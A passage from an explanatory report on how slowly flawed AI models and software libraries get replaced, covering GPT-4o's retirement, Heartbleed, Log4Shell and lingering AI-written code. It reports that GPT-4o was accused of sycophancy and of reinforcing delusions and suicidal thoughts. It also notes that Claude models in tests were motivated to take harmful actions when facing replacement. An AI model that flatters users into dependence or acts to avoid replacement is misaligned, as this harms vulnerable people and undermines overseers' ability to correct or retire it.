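These rates are probably higher than in many real products. Xu and Wu chose tests that the models sometimes fail, because an item that every model always gets right can't reveal a change. A simple task such as ticket sorting might show far fewer regressions. Even so, a customer that migrates to escape one known flaw risks picking up several unknown ones. That risk is a good reason to test before migrating, but it can also become an excuse for delay.

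### How GitLab plans a migration

GitLab, which sells a software development platform, publishes its procedure for changing models as the *Model Migration Process*. Under this procedure, a simple update from the same provider takes one to two weeks, and a complex one takes one to two months or longer. A central team adds the new model to the company's gateway and checks that it works there. The teams responsible for each feature then adjust their prompts and run evaluations.

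Each team puts the new model behind a feature flag, a switch that controls which users get it. The team starts with a small share of users, watches the results and gradually adds more. If something goes wrong, it turns the flag off and users return to the old model. This works only while the provider still runs the old model, which is one reason to start migrating early.

GitLab aims to finish migrating at least two to four weeks before a provider's cutoff. With 60 days' notice, that leaves 32 to 46 days, which is plenty for a simple update but may be too little for a complex one. The page does not report how often GitLab meets this target.

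### What could make customers move sooner

Kim recommends longer notice and argues that providers would lose few customers by giving it, since only 8% of migrations went to another company's model. But Kim's argument leaves out the computing capacity that old models take up.

Retirement warnings in API responses would reach people whom emails miss. Several developers in the GitHub study learned of a retirement only from an error message, and an email doesn't help if it goes to a contractor who set up the account and left. A warning in each response could appear in the product's own logs, but someone still has to read them, and Kim cites research showing that Java programmers largely ignore warnings about outdated code. A stronger measure is an automatic check that compares a program's model names with the providers' retirement lists and blocks new releases when a retirement date is near.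 Kim expects that this would have prevented most of the late migrations, but has not tested it. The check also wouldn't help a finished product that nobody is updating.

Keeping model names in one configuration file makes switching easier but doesn't ensure that customers switch. Some projects in the study already sent their calls through an abstraction layer, code that lets a program use different models in the same way. Their migrations were late 70% of the time, compared with 72% for projects without one. The median migration added 20 lines in projects with a layer and eight in projects without one, although Kim says a layer makes the fix smaller. This may be because larger applications are more likely to have a layer.

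Automated tests ease the main burden of migrating, which is finding out whether the new model works. Tursio's test set helped cut its migrations from months to weeks. Few developers seem to have such tests, as only 4.5% of the matched commit messages mention an evaluation or a test suite. Software can also do some of the prompt rewriting. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* reports that automated translation matched prompts written by experts and cut manual revision by 97%. The meaning of the instructions carried over reliably, but output formats and provider-specific formatting still needed adjustment.

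Tests and configuration files help customers leave a flawed model quickly, whether or not it has a shutdown date. Longer notice can keep them on it longer. In the earlier example, shutting the model down 60 days after the fix would halve the number of flawed outputs produced after the fix, but waiting a year would prevent fewer than 2% of them. However, short notice removes the flaw partly by breaking products that still use the model. When Anthropic gave about two months' notice, most developers in the study changed their code only after the model was gone.

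A provider can ease this conflict by telling customers about a flaw immediately, so that those it affects can move first, and setting the shutdown date late enough for the others to test carefully. If a flaw could seriously hurt people and no patch can suppress it, a sudden outage may do less harm than keeping the version running.

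## Why users resisted the retirement of GPT-4o

Companies often put off replacing an old model because switching costs money and may break something. Many ChatGPT users fought to keep GPT-4o because they liked its manner, which was close to what OpenAI and others regarded as a flaw.

### Removed, restored and removed again

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Most users lost access to the old model at once. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration.

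Within hours, thousands of people posted petitions and complaints. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) cites press coverage of a student telling Sam Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, Altman acknowledged the complaints and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an optional older model for paying customers. TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026) reports that Altman also promised "plenty of notice" before any retirement. OpenAI later said that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming, and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

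The dispute continued after GPT-4o returned to service. In late September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. Some people who had chosen GPT-4o were therefore getting answers from another model in conversations that mattered to them.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. Fifteen days was short notice, and OpenAI gave more for some later retirements, with its *Model Release Notes* listing 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3. API customers also lost their only access to the later version of GPT-4o that ChatGPT users knew when the alias `chatgpt-4o-latest` stopped working on 17 February.

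The number of protest posts peaked that month, above the high of the previous August. This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

### How many people still chose GPT-4o

OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o when it did because it had improved the personality of its newer models and because only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. News sites such as eWeek repeated the 0.1% figure, but OpenAI is its only source and did not say which users it had counted.

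If OpenAI's 0.1% figure was a share of everyone who used ChatGPT on a given day, that total included free users, who could not select GPT-4o. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could select it. A daily count also misses most of the people who used GPT-4o once a week. Even with these adjustments, the model's remaining users were a small minority, though 0.1% of every 100 million users is 100,000 people.

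### What people said they had lost

Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from X, written by 381 accounts between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten themes it contained. About 27% of the posts expressed emotional attachment to the model, 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. Most posts fitted none of the ten themes.

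Some of the losses were practical. Users had learned the model's quirks, found prompts that worked, and built routines around its output. One user described GPT-4o as a "partner in my creative business" and called its removal without warning a huge blow. Others found GPT-5 less creative, or disliked its manner even if it was smarter.

Other people mourned GPT-4o as a companion. One, who had named ChatGPT Rui, wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui". Another credited the model with saving them from anxiety and depression. A more capable model could not replace GPT-4o for people like these, because they had lost a particular character and the history they shared with it.

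Many also objected to having no say. Lai searched the posts for words about losing a choice and found that 28% of posts with such words also used the language of rights, consent or fair process, compared with 15% of the rest. Among the 31 posts with the strongest words, such as "forced", the share was 52%. The language of grief and friendship showed no clear link to words about losing a choice. Some link with the language of rights was to be expected, even though Lai's two word lists did not overlap, because complaining about a lost choice is close to claiming a right to choose.

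*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* covers a longer period, with 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-4o mini sorted the posts into categories. Of these, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it, and a post could count towards two categories.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship | 37% |
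| Style and quality of the answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personal help and a shared working history | 11% |

In 46% of the 27,560 posts containing a demand, users asked OpenAI to explain or answer for its decisions. In 42%, they asked it to keep or restore the model, and in only 1% did they ask for compensation or similar redress. Alternatives were the main subject of only 2% of the posts clear enough to classify.

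These percentages are provisional. One human reader and a majority of five AI models agreed only moderately to well about the reasons in a sample of 200 posts, and nobody has yet run the same check on the demands. Both studies also drew on a hashtag that calls for keeping GPT-4o. People who preferred GPT-5 had little reason to use that hashtag, so the posts show why people protested but not how common their feelings were.

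Users called the newer models "robotic" and "soulless". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested such complaints and disputes that the difference lay in empathy. It suggests that attachment and grief explain the protest better than a rational judgement that the new models were less capable. That explanation fits the posts about lost friends, but it is less convincing for users whose working routines stopped giving usable results. A newer model can also score as well as GPT-4o for empathy and still write in a voice that its users do not want.

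### The case against GPT-4o's manner

OpenAI had already withdrawn one version of GPT-4o for flattery, in April 2025. It also said GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o partly by reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance." In November 2025 a member of its technical staff who posts as "roon" called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon. The post, since deleted, added to the protesters' anger.

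McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes a suit filed in Los Angeles on 6 November 2025. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT, after its upgrade to GPT-4o, caused the mental illness and suicide of Zane Shamblin, who was 23. *California Cases to Watch in 2026* reports that ChatGPT users and the families of people who died by suicide accuse OpenAI of knowingly releasing a sycophantic, manipulative and addictive version of its chatbot.

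MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported on 3 February that a San Francisco judge had granted a request to coordinate 12 of these suits. Coordination lets one court handle the issues the cases share. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs claim that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, describes the shared issue in its *Case Update* as whether GPT-4o is a defective product.

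The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group had grown to 33 suits by 1 December 2026. Most claim strict product liability, negligence or wrongful death. Under strict liability, a company can be responsible for a defective product even if it was not careless. OpenAI argues that strict liability should not apply because ChatGPT is a service. The families reply that putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety was a design defect. The parties were still disputing this in December.

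States have sued OpenAI too. Florida did so in June 2026, and eight more filed separate suits on 14 October. They mainly claim that OpenAI misled the public about safety. The eight states also treat sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company set out to manipulate users and make them dependent (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

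Some of the private suits may concern later models. One is about Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died in April 2026. According to his family's complaint, he began expressing suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT in late March, more than a month after OpenAI had removed GPT-4o, which, if true, means that retiring the model did not end the danger.

These are all allegations, and they don't contradict the people who say GPT-4o helped them, because the same readiness to agree and console could comfort one person and feed another's delusion. Neither the protest posts nor the complaints show how often each happened.

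### When users value the flaw

An agreeable manner is a harder flaw to detect and remove than a tendency to misread tables. Customers who notice misread tables want a fix, and their complaints help the developer find the fault. The people most affected by an agreeable manner may instead give the answers a thumbs-up and protest when the developer changes them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which would make the attachment itself a safety problem.

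Protest kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months. The added exposure depends heavily on who stayed, and a small remaining share of traffic can account for a disproportionate share of the harm. Suppose that, of the 10 million daily calls in the earlier example, 0.1% remained on the flawed version for the 190 days between the two removals. At the average rate of one flawed output in 10,000 calls, they would produce one a day, or 190 in total. But people who stay for a model's agreeable manner probably draw out that manner more often than the average user does. If 1 in 100 of their calls led to a flawed answer, the total would be 19,000.

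Users also resist patches. Switching sensitive conversations to another model was a way to limit GPT-4o's risks while it stayed in service, and many users noticed. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, 21% of posts that made a demand objected to interventions in the model's behaviour, a category that includes this kind of switching.

OpenAI has tried to separate warmth from flattery. It adjusted the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and let users choose a style such as "Friendly" and set how warm and enthusiastic the answers should be. The distinction makes sense, since an answer can be warm and still include a warning that a plan is dangerous. These changes would satisfy people who mainly missed the tone, but they offer less to someone who wanted Rui back, and nothing to someone who valued GPT-4o because it always agreed with them.

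Business customers have different reasons for staying with GPT-4o. A firm that built a ticket sorter on it is probably not attached to the model and would accept any replacement that passed its tests at a reasonable cost. More time and better tests would make it easier for that firm to switch. OpenAI also lets enterprise and education customers switch on some older models for a limited transition period, according to *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. Extra time lets a company rewrite its prompts, but someone who uses the model as a companion may only become more attached to it.

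The two groups overlap. The creative professional in Lai's study stood to lose both a business and a "partner", and a company that sells a companionship app may lose customers if the character changes.

### Anthropic's promise to keep old models

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), Anthropic acknowledged that retiring a model has drawbacks even when the new one is clearly better. In response, it promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists.

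Users' attachment to models is only one reason for Anthropic's commitments on model deprecation. Retiring a model also prevents researchers from studying it, and Anthropic considers the possible welfare of the models themselves. It also cites a safety risk, because some Claude models in tests were motivated to take harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Anthropic therefore also interviews each model before retiring it and asks for its perspective on being retired. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

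Stored weights produce no outputs, so preserving them avoids the exposure to flawed outputs that comes with keeping a model in service, but it also does little for people who want to use the model now. Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, quotes Anthropic as saying that the cost and complexity of public access grow roughly in proportion to the number of models it keeps available. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised Anthropic's promise to preserve weights as a first step that went further than other labs had, but also wanted practical ways to preserve some access.

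About 3.5% of the posts in which GPT-4o's defenders made a demand called for long-term preservation or independent use, for example by publishing the weights. Publishing them would let people keep their companion or writing partner, but OpenAI could no longer withdraw the model from someone who was being harmed by it.

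## What Heartbleed and Log4Shell show about slow repair

There is little data on how fast customers leave a flawed AI model that still works. Researchers have much better data on two software flaws, Heartbleed in 2014 and Log4Shell in 2021. Each was a mistake in a library, ready-made code that programmers build into their own programs, so it ended up in a huge number of unrelated products. The maintainers released a fix for Heartbleed six days after learning of it, and one for Log4Shell after 16 days. Getting the fixes into the products that used the libraries took much longer, and for Log4Shell it is still going on.

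### How Heartbleed leaked memory

OpenSSL is a free library that websites, mail servers and other programs use to encrypt connections. One of its features, Heartbeat, lets a computer check that the machine at the other end is still responding. The computer sends some data and states its length, and the other machine sends the same data back.

OpenSSL did not check a message's stated length against its actual length. An attacker could send a very short message, claim that it was 64 kilobytes long, and get back the message plus whatever came next in the server's memory, which might include passwords or the server's private encryption key. The fix discards any message whose stated length exceeds its actual length.

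OpenSSL released the code containing the Heartbleed flaw in March 2012. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014) reports that Neel Mehta of Google discovered the flaw on 21 March 2014 and the security firm Codenomicon on 2 April. Google and a few other large internet companies protected their own servers before OpenSSL announced the flaw on 7 April. Cisco and the makers of the Ubuntu operating system learned of it from the announcement.

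### Patching in the first two months

Durumeric and colleagues tracked websites that use HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web, among the million most popular sites.

| Date in 2014 | HTTPS sites still vulnerable |
|---|---|
| 7 April | 24–55% (estimate) |
| 9 April | 11.5% |
| 4 June | 3.1% |

The first figure is an estimate because the researchers' scans began two days after the announcement. The lower bound counts sites that ran affected server software and supported two encryption features that OpenSSL had added at the same time as Heartbeat. The upper bound assumes every site that ran affected software with Heartbeat switched on had been vulnerable.

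By these figures, between half and four-fifths of the vulnerable sites patched within two days, and about nine in ten within two months. The biggest sites patched fastest. At least 44 of the top 100 had been vulnerable, and only five were still vulnerable after 22 hours.

Heartbleed patching soon slowed. Kudelski Security's *heartbleed lets patch the internet* (2014) reports scans of the whole internet on four consecutive days. The number of vulnerable machines fell by 164,000 from the first day to the second, then by 97,000 and 36,000 over the next two days, leaving 1.47 million. The last two days were a weekend, which may explain part of the slowdown.

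By late April, patching had almost stopped. Of the servers that Durumeric and colleagues found vulnerable on 24 April, only 0.36% tested safe a week later. At that rate, fixing half of them would have taken more than three and a half years. The comparison left out servers that had changed their certificates, so the true pace was probably somewhat faster. More than half of the vulnerable machines were devices such as printers, security cameras and firewalls, and many of their owners probably had no way to install a fix.

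Hosting companies caused one late exception to the slow pace of repair. On 9 April, ten networks, most belonging to hosting or cloud companies, contained 57% of all vulnerable HTTPS servers. When a few of these companies patched their machines on 22 and 23 April, the vulnerable share of all HTTPS servers fell from 4.6% to 2.6% in one day.

### Patched servers with old keys

Patching a server stopped it from leaking memory, but an attacker who had already copied its private key could still impersonate the site. Owners therefore also had to create a new key, get a new certificate (the digital document that ties a key to a site's name) and revoke the old certificate so that browsers would stop trusting it.

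Of the sites still vulnerable to Heartbleed on 9 April, 73% patched within a month but only 10% replaced their certificates. Of those that replaced them, 14% kept the same private key, which made the replacement useless, and only 19% revoked the old certificate. About 2% of these slower sites therefore both replaced their certificates and revoked the old ones.

*Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, another 2014 study, found that over 73% of vulnerable certificates had not been reissued after three weeks, and over 87% had not been revoked. A fifth of the unrevoked certificates would stay valid for at least two more years. The reissue rate of under 27% is better than the 10%, probably because the study included sites that had patched in the first two days.

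Durumeric and colleagues suspect that many owners skipped this work because they did not know whether anyone had stolen their key. They compared Heartbleed with a 2008 flaw in the Debian operating system that had definitely produced weak keys. Owners patched Heartbleed faster than the Debian flaw but replaced their certificates more slowly. A company whose model misread one invoice in 10,000 faces similar uncertainty, since it knows some of its records are wrong but not which ones.

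### An experiment with emails

Three weeks after the announcement, Durumeric and colleagues wrote to the operators of networks that still had vulnerable servers. They split 4,648 contact addresses at random into two groups and emailed one group on 28 April and the other on 7 May. Each email listed the vulnerable servers on the recipient's network and linked to a repair guide.

| Contacts that had begun patching | Emailed on 28 April | Not yet emailed |
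|---|---|---|
| After one day | 20.6% | 10.8% |
| After eight days | 39.5% | 26.8% |

The second group caught up once it got the email, and both groups levelled off at about 57%. The researchers counted a contact as soon as one of its servers was safe, so the 57% includes people who had left other servers unrepaired.

All seventeen operators who answered a follow-up survey had already known about Heartbleed and done some repairs. They most often said that their own scans had missed the servers that were still vulnerable, or that someone else controlled them. Since these operators already knew the flaw was dangerous, the email seems to have helped by identifying particular machines. However, they were a small and unusually cooperative group, and a less famous flaw might have drawn less response.

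### Log4Shell and the missing customer list

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to keep records, called logs, of what they do. In 2013 its volunteer maintainers accepted a feature that let a log message refer to data stored elsewhere, which Log4j would fetch. An attacker could put a reference to their own server into any text the program logged, such as a username. Log4j would fetch code from that server and run it, and the attacker could take control of the machine.

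The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) that a security expert could have spotted the danger in 2013, but the volunteers who maintained Log4j had no such reviewer. An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw on 24 November 2021, and the maintainers worked on the fix in public, as open-source projects often do. On 9 December a security company posted about the flaw on WeChat, and the maintainers rushed out the fix the next day. The Board thought it plausible that someone had discovered the flaw by reading the draft fix, but could not confirm this. AI providers run the same risk when they announce changes to their safeguards in detail.

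Nobody had a list of Log4j's users, because the maintainers give the library away without tracking who takes it, and many programs contain it without their owners' knowledge. Companies had to search their own systems and ask their suppliers about theirs. One US federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response, or about 16 years of full-time work for one person.

A software bill of materials, which lists a program's components, should make vulnerable copies of Log4j easy to find. The Board spoke to groups representing organisations that used these lists, but none reported finding vulnerable copies with them. The lists often lacked version numbers and described components inconsistently.

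Upgrading could disrupt a company's systems. Researchers also kept finding related flaws, so the maintainers released three more versions in December. Some companies first used stopgaps, such as deleting the dangerous file from Log4j or filtering incoming traffic. Like a safety classifier in front of a flawed model, these measures reduced the danger but left the old version in place.

The Board found fewer attacks than many experts had predicted, though victims often kept no records of attacks or did not report them. It expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

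Companies still face the same inventory problem. Researchers used AI to find Java4Shell, a flaw in the software that runs Java programs, according to Arntz's *Java4Shell* (2026). The fix came out on 17 November 2026. CrowdSec's *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938)* (2026) advises companies to update every copy, including those bundled inside other products. Kovacs's *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories* (2026) reported that Cisco, Red Hat and others were still working on their own updates two days after the fix. CrowdSec had seen no mass exploitation by 30 November.

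### Packages that wait for other packages

Some products could not get the Log4j fix until other developers had updated their software. In December 2021, Google (2021) found that more than 17,000 packages in Maven Central, the main public collection of Java packages, depended on the vulnerable part of Log4j. This was about 4% of the collection. An earlier count of 35,863 had included packages that depended on a second part, which turned out to be safe.

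In the earlier count, more than 80% of the affected packages used Log4j only indirectly, through other packages. Most were five levels away from it. If each maintainer along the way needs two weeks after the previous one has finished, the fix takes ten weeks to reach the fifth level. It may also never get there, because if each of the five maintainers has a 90% chance of still being active, all five will release an update only 59% of the time.

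The maker of the final program can avoid the wait by requesting a newer version of Log4j directly, but only if they know Log4j is there. This shortcut usually doesn't exist for models. The company that rents the ticket sorter described earlier cannot replace the model inside it and has to wait for the vendor to do so.

Java packages usually request one exact version of each component, which is much like pinning a model. JavaScript packages more often accept a range of versions, and the next build picks the newest one allowed, much as a model alias does. Google notes that ranges spread fixes faster but can also bring in new problems.

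On 19 December 2021, nine days after the first fix, a quarter of the packages affected by Log4Shell had a repaired version. That was fast for Maven Central, where fewer than half of the packages affected by earlier critical flaws had ever been fixed.

### Four years of vulnerable downloads

In March 2022, 41% of Log4j downloads were still of vulnerable versions, according to CyberTalk's *over 40 of log4j downloads are still vulnerable*. Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026) reports that the share had fallen to 13% by 2025, which still meant more than 42 million downloads that year. Sonatype runs Maven Central and also sells tools for managing such risks. Its *Unnecessary Risk* (2025) gives figures for ten countries, ranging from 8% in Brazil and France to 29% in India.

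These are counts of downloads, not of programs in use, and one automated build system can download the same file many times. Data on applications suggest a smaller problem. ITPro's *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?* cites a December 2023 study by the security company Veracode, which found the original Log4Shell flaw in 2.8% of about 38,000 applications. But 32% used Log4j 1.x, which its maintainers abandoned in 2015 and which has other unrepaired flaws.

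Less famous flaws last much longer. Sonatype calculated how many downloads of other Java libraries were still of vulnerable versions:

| Library | Fix released | Vulnerable share of 2025 downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Log4j | December 2021 | 13% |
| jdom2 | December 2021 | 58% |
| commons-compress | February 2024 | 46% |
| snappy | May 2024 | 99.6% |
| commons-lang 2.6 | July 2025 | 99.9% (since the fix) |

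The maintainers of jdom2 and Log4j released their fixes in the same month, and neither required a major upgrade. Log4Shell's publicity and severity are likely reasons for the difference, since the jdom2 flaw only lets attackers crash a program. Most model flaws get about as much attention as the one in jdom2.

The fix for commons-lang exists only in a newer generation of the library, and moving to it means rewriting a lot of code. The flaw is also minor and the fix was only months old, so the 99.9% doesn't reflect the rewriting alone. Still, moving to a new model resembles this upgrade more than the Log4j one.

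Sonatype could in principle delete the vulnerable versions of Log4j from Maven Central, but CyberTalk explains that this would be risky because automated build systems request specific versions. Deletion also would not affect copies already in use. In November 2026, *BO Team Used Log4Shell to Breach a Russian Developer* (Reyes, 2026) described an attack on a software company that had left a server unpatched. The attackers reached the machine that the company used to sign its programs as genuine.

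Sonatype reports that 14% of the Log4j packages affected by Log4Shell are no longer supported. These packages will never get a fix from their maintainers, so their users have to replace them or pay someone else to repair them.

### Libraries and models compared

| | Copied library | Hosted model | Downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can repair a copy in use? | Whoever runs the product | The host, for all its customers at once | Whoever runs the copy |
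| Does the maker know who uses it? | Usually not | It knows its direct customers | Usually not |
| Can the maker stop people using an old version? | No | Yes, on its own service | No |
| What else does the repair change? | Often very little | Little for a serving bug, but a new model can change any answer | A new model can change any answer |
| How can a user confirm the repair? | Often with one definite test | Often only with many test requests | Often only with many test requests |

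The provider of a hosted model is in a far better position than the maintainers of Log4j were. It can repair its own serving stack without asking customers to do anything, much as the hosting companies repaired thousands of customers' servers in a day. It also records which accounts call which snapshot, so it knows which customers use each one.

Providers already email customers about model retirements, so they could repeat the Heartbleed email experiment with little effort by emailing customers about flaws. Their messages would be less precise, because Durumeric and colleagues could tell an operator exactly which servers were vulnerable, while a provider often cannot tell whether a customer's product ever triggers the flaw. If the customer is a software vendor, the provider also may not know who uses the vendor's product.

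### Testing whether a flaw has gone

Researchers could test a server for Heartbleed by sending it one malformed message, which only a vulnerable server would answer. Their scanner sometimes timed out and wrongly passed 6.5 to 10.5% of servers, but they could scan again.

A rare flaw in a model is much harder to rule out. Suppose the old version gave a flawed answer to 1 request in 10,000. If the new version has the same flaw rate, it has about a 5% chance of answering 30,000 random requests correctly (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A tester therefore needs about 30,000 correct answers in a row to be reasonably sure that the rate has dropped, and a person or program has to check each one. Testing takes far fewer requests if the tester knows what triggers the flaw, such as tables with merged cells.

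People may not agree on which answers are too flattering or too long. A developer can make a model less agreeable, but no test shows when the flaw is gone.

A new model can also change answers unrelated to the flaw. The Heartbleed fix discarded malformed messages and did not affect normal ones, but the new models that Xu and Wu tested did clearly worse on some items even when their average score rose. So customers have a better reason to delay replacing a model than most website owners had to delay patching OpenSSL.

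Delayed repair also causes harm differently in servers and in models. An unpatched server does no harm until someone attacks it, so many owners who ignored Log4Shell probably lost nothing. A model that misreads tables makes errors every day without an attacker. But most of those errors are small, while one successful attack can expose all of a company's data.

### Slow customers and shutdown dates

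After Heartbleed, most server owners patched quickly and a minority hardly patched at all. This suggests that the earlier examples of exposure were too simple, because they assumed that half of the remaining calls move to the fixed version every 60 days, however long ago the fix came out.

Suppose instead that 80% of calls come from attentive customers, who move half of their remaining calls off the old version every 14 days. The other 20% come from slow customers, who move half of theirs only every 1,000 days. As before, the flaw spoils 1,000 outputs a day at full traffic.

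| Flawed outputs after the fix | Everyone moves at the same pace | Fast majority, slow minority |
|---|---|---|
| No shutdown | 86,600 | 305,000 |
| Shutdown after 180 days | 75,700 | 50,000 |

The shutdown prevents an eighth of the flawed outputs if everyone moves at the same pace, but five-sixths if a minority is slow. The 1,000 days is a guess, though servers were being repaired more slowly than that in late April 2014.

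Shutdown dates are the best reason to expect that hosted models won't repeat Log4j's history. A library has no shutdown date, so its slowest users can keep an old version for years. Most developers in the GitHub study of retired models also moved late, but by then the provider had shut the old model down, so it could not produce more flawed answers.

### Downloaded weights

The pessimistic lessons apply most directly to open-weight models, whose developers cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. Those copies are also hard to find. Ma and colleagues found that many applications don't list the models they use. A company that buys such an application may not know that it contains a model.

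Fine-tuned models can be harder to repair than programs that contain a flawed library. A programmer can often replace Log4j with a fixed version without changing the rest of the program. But the owner of a fine-tuned model has to repeat the fine-tuning on a corrected base model, which may not exist if the developer has stopped working on that model.

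## Faulty output that stays in code and documents

Replacing or shutting down a flawed model prevents it from making new errors but doesn't correct anything it has already written. A customer who migrates to a better model keeps the code, contracts and records that the old one wrote, and may use them for years. Attackers can exploit an insecure function for as long as the program containing it is in use, whereas a wrong answer in a closed chat window may do no further harm.

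### One insecure function

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes an insecure function that the coding assistant GitHub Copilot added to Data Formulator, an open-source program from Microsoft. The function took a table's name from the user and pasted it straight into a database command. Someone who typed part of a command instead of a name might have made the database run it and reveal private data, a weakness known as SQL injection.

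The developer could have caught the problem when Copilot suggested the code, but not just by trying it out, because the function worked with ordinary table names. A static analysis tool, which examines code without running it, can flag this pattern at once.

Developers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague can check for faults before merging it into the program. But *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of coding agents' pull requests had no recorded human review. The amount of review also varies by agent. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five agents and found that Copilot's pull requests got the most human reviews, 3.6 on average.

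After a merge, everyone who installs the new version gets the function. Other parts of the program may start to call it, which makes it harder to change. Data Formulator's maintainer removed the unsafe command after several weeks, but by then anyone could have copied it into another project. A copy has no link to the original, so the fix doesn't reach it and its owner has to find the problem separately. An AI agent that reads the function for guidance may repeat the unsafe pattern in new code. Switching Copilot to a better model would not have repaired the original or any copy.

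### How long problems survive

Liu and colleagues studied 302,579 commits by five AI coding assistants in 6,299 GitHub projects. They ran static analysis before and after each commit to identify the problems it introduced, then checked whether those problems were still in the project's latest version. Of the 464,900 problems they could track, 22.7% were still there.

| Age of the problem | Problems tracked | Still present |
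|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

Old problems were about as likely to remain as recent ones. This suggests that developers fix most problems early and leave many of the rest unfixed, although the age groups come from different projects.

Most of the problems were minor. About 89% were "code smells" such as unused variables, 6% could make a program fail and 5% concerned security. The assistants removed slightly more code smells than they introduced, but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they removed. The survival figure is approximate. In a manual check of 99 problems, 14% were false alarms, and the researchers' program was wrong about the survival of 15%.

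*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 648,959 lines of code in 215 projects and found that developers did not change AI-written lines sooner than human-written ones. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed 182 projects for a year and found no significant difference between the two in the overall rate of change, although AI-written code needed more bug fixes.

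| Measure | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests with a confirmed fix within 30 days (Takerngsaksiri and colleagues) | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| Lines changed by a bug fix within 180 days (Xia and Miller) | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| Bug fixes as a share of later changes (Rahman and colleagues) | 35.6% | 32.5% |
| Pull requests with a password or key in the code (*Not All Agents Are Equal*) | 0.9% | 2.2% |

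More fixes to AI-written code can mean that it has more faults or that people repair it more diligently. Xia and Miller found that a security scanner gave 1.51 times as many serious warnings per line for AI-written code as for code classed as human-written, which suggests more faults. Some of the code classed as human-written probably had AI help that left no trace, which would make the measured differences smaller than the real ones.

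The gap may also be shrinking. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that AI pull requests introduced fewer bugs over time, and suggests better models or more experienced reviewers as possible reasons.

### A second pin inside the product

A model can also leave an insecure library version in a product. Python programs often list the libraries they need in a file called `requirements.txt`. If a model writes `requests==2.31.0` there, every new installation gets that version of the Requests library until someone edits the file. The product then pins both a model and a library version. Migrating to a newer model doesn't update the library, and the library version, unlike the model, has no shutdown date to force a change.

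*Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested which library versions models specify. Ten models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were given 1,000 Stack Overflow questions covering 267 Python libraries. Each model answered every question twice, once with version numbers in comments beside the code and once with a requirements file. The researchers checked whether each version existed, had a known vulnerability, installed, and was compatible with the model's code. The table gives the range across the ten models.

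| | Versions in comments | Requirements file |
|---|---|---|
| Library uses with a version named | 27–95% | 6–59% |
| Answers with at least one vulnerable version | 37–56% | 22–44% |
| Vulnerable versions rated critical or high | 63–75% | 12–79% |
| Answers that installed and passed a compatibility check | 20–63% | 45–67% |

Depending on the model, 72% to 91% of these vulnerabilities were public before its training data ended. The models tend to name versions that were common in older code, and the median version they named dated from 9 to 31 months before their training data ended. About 11% of the versions in comments did not exist.

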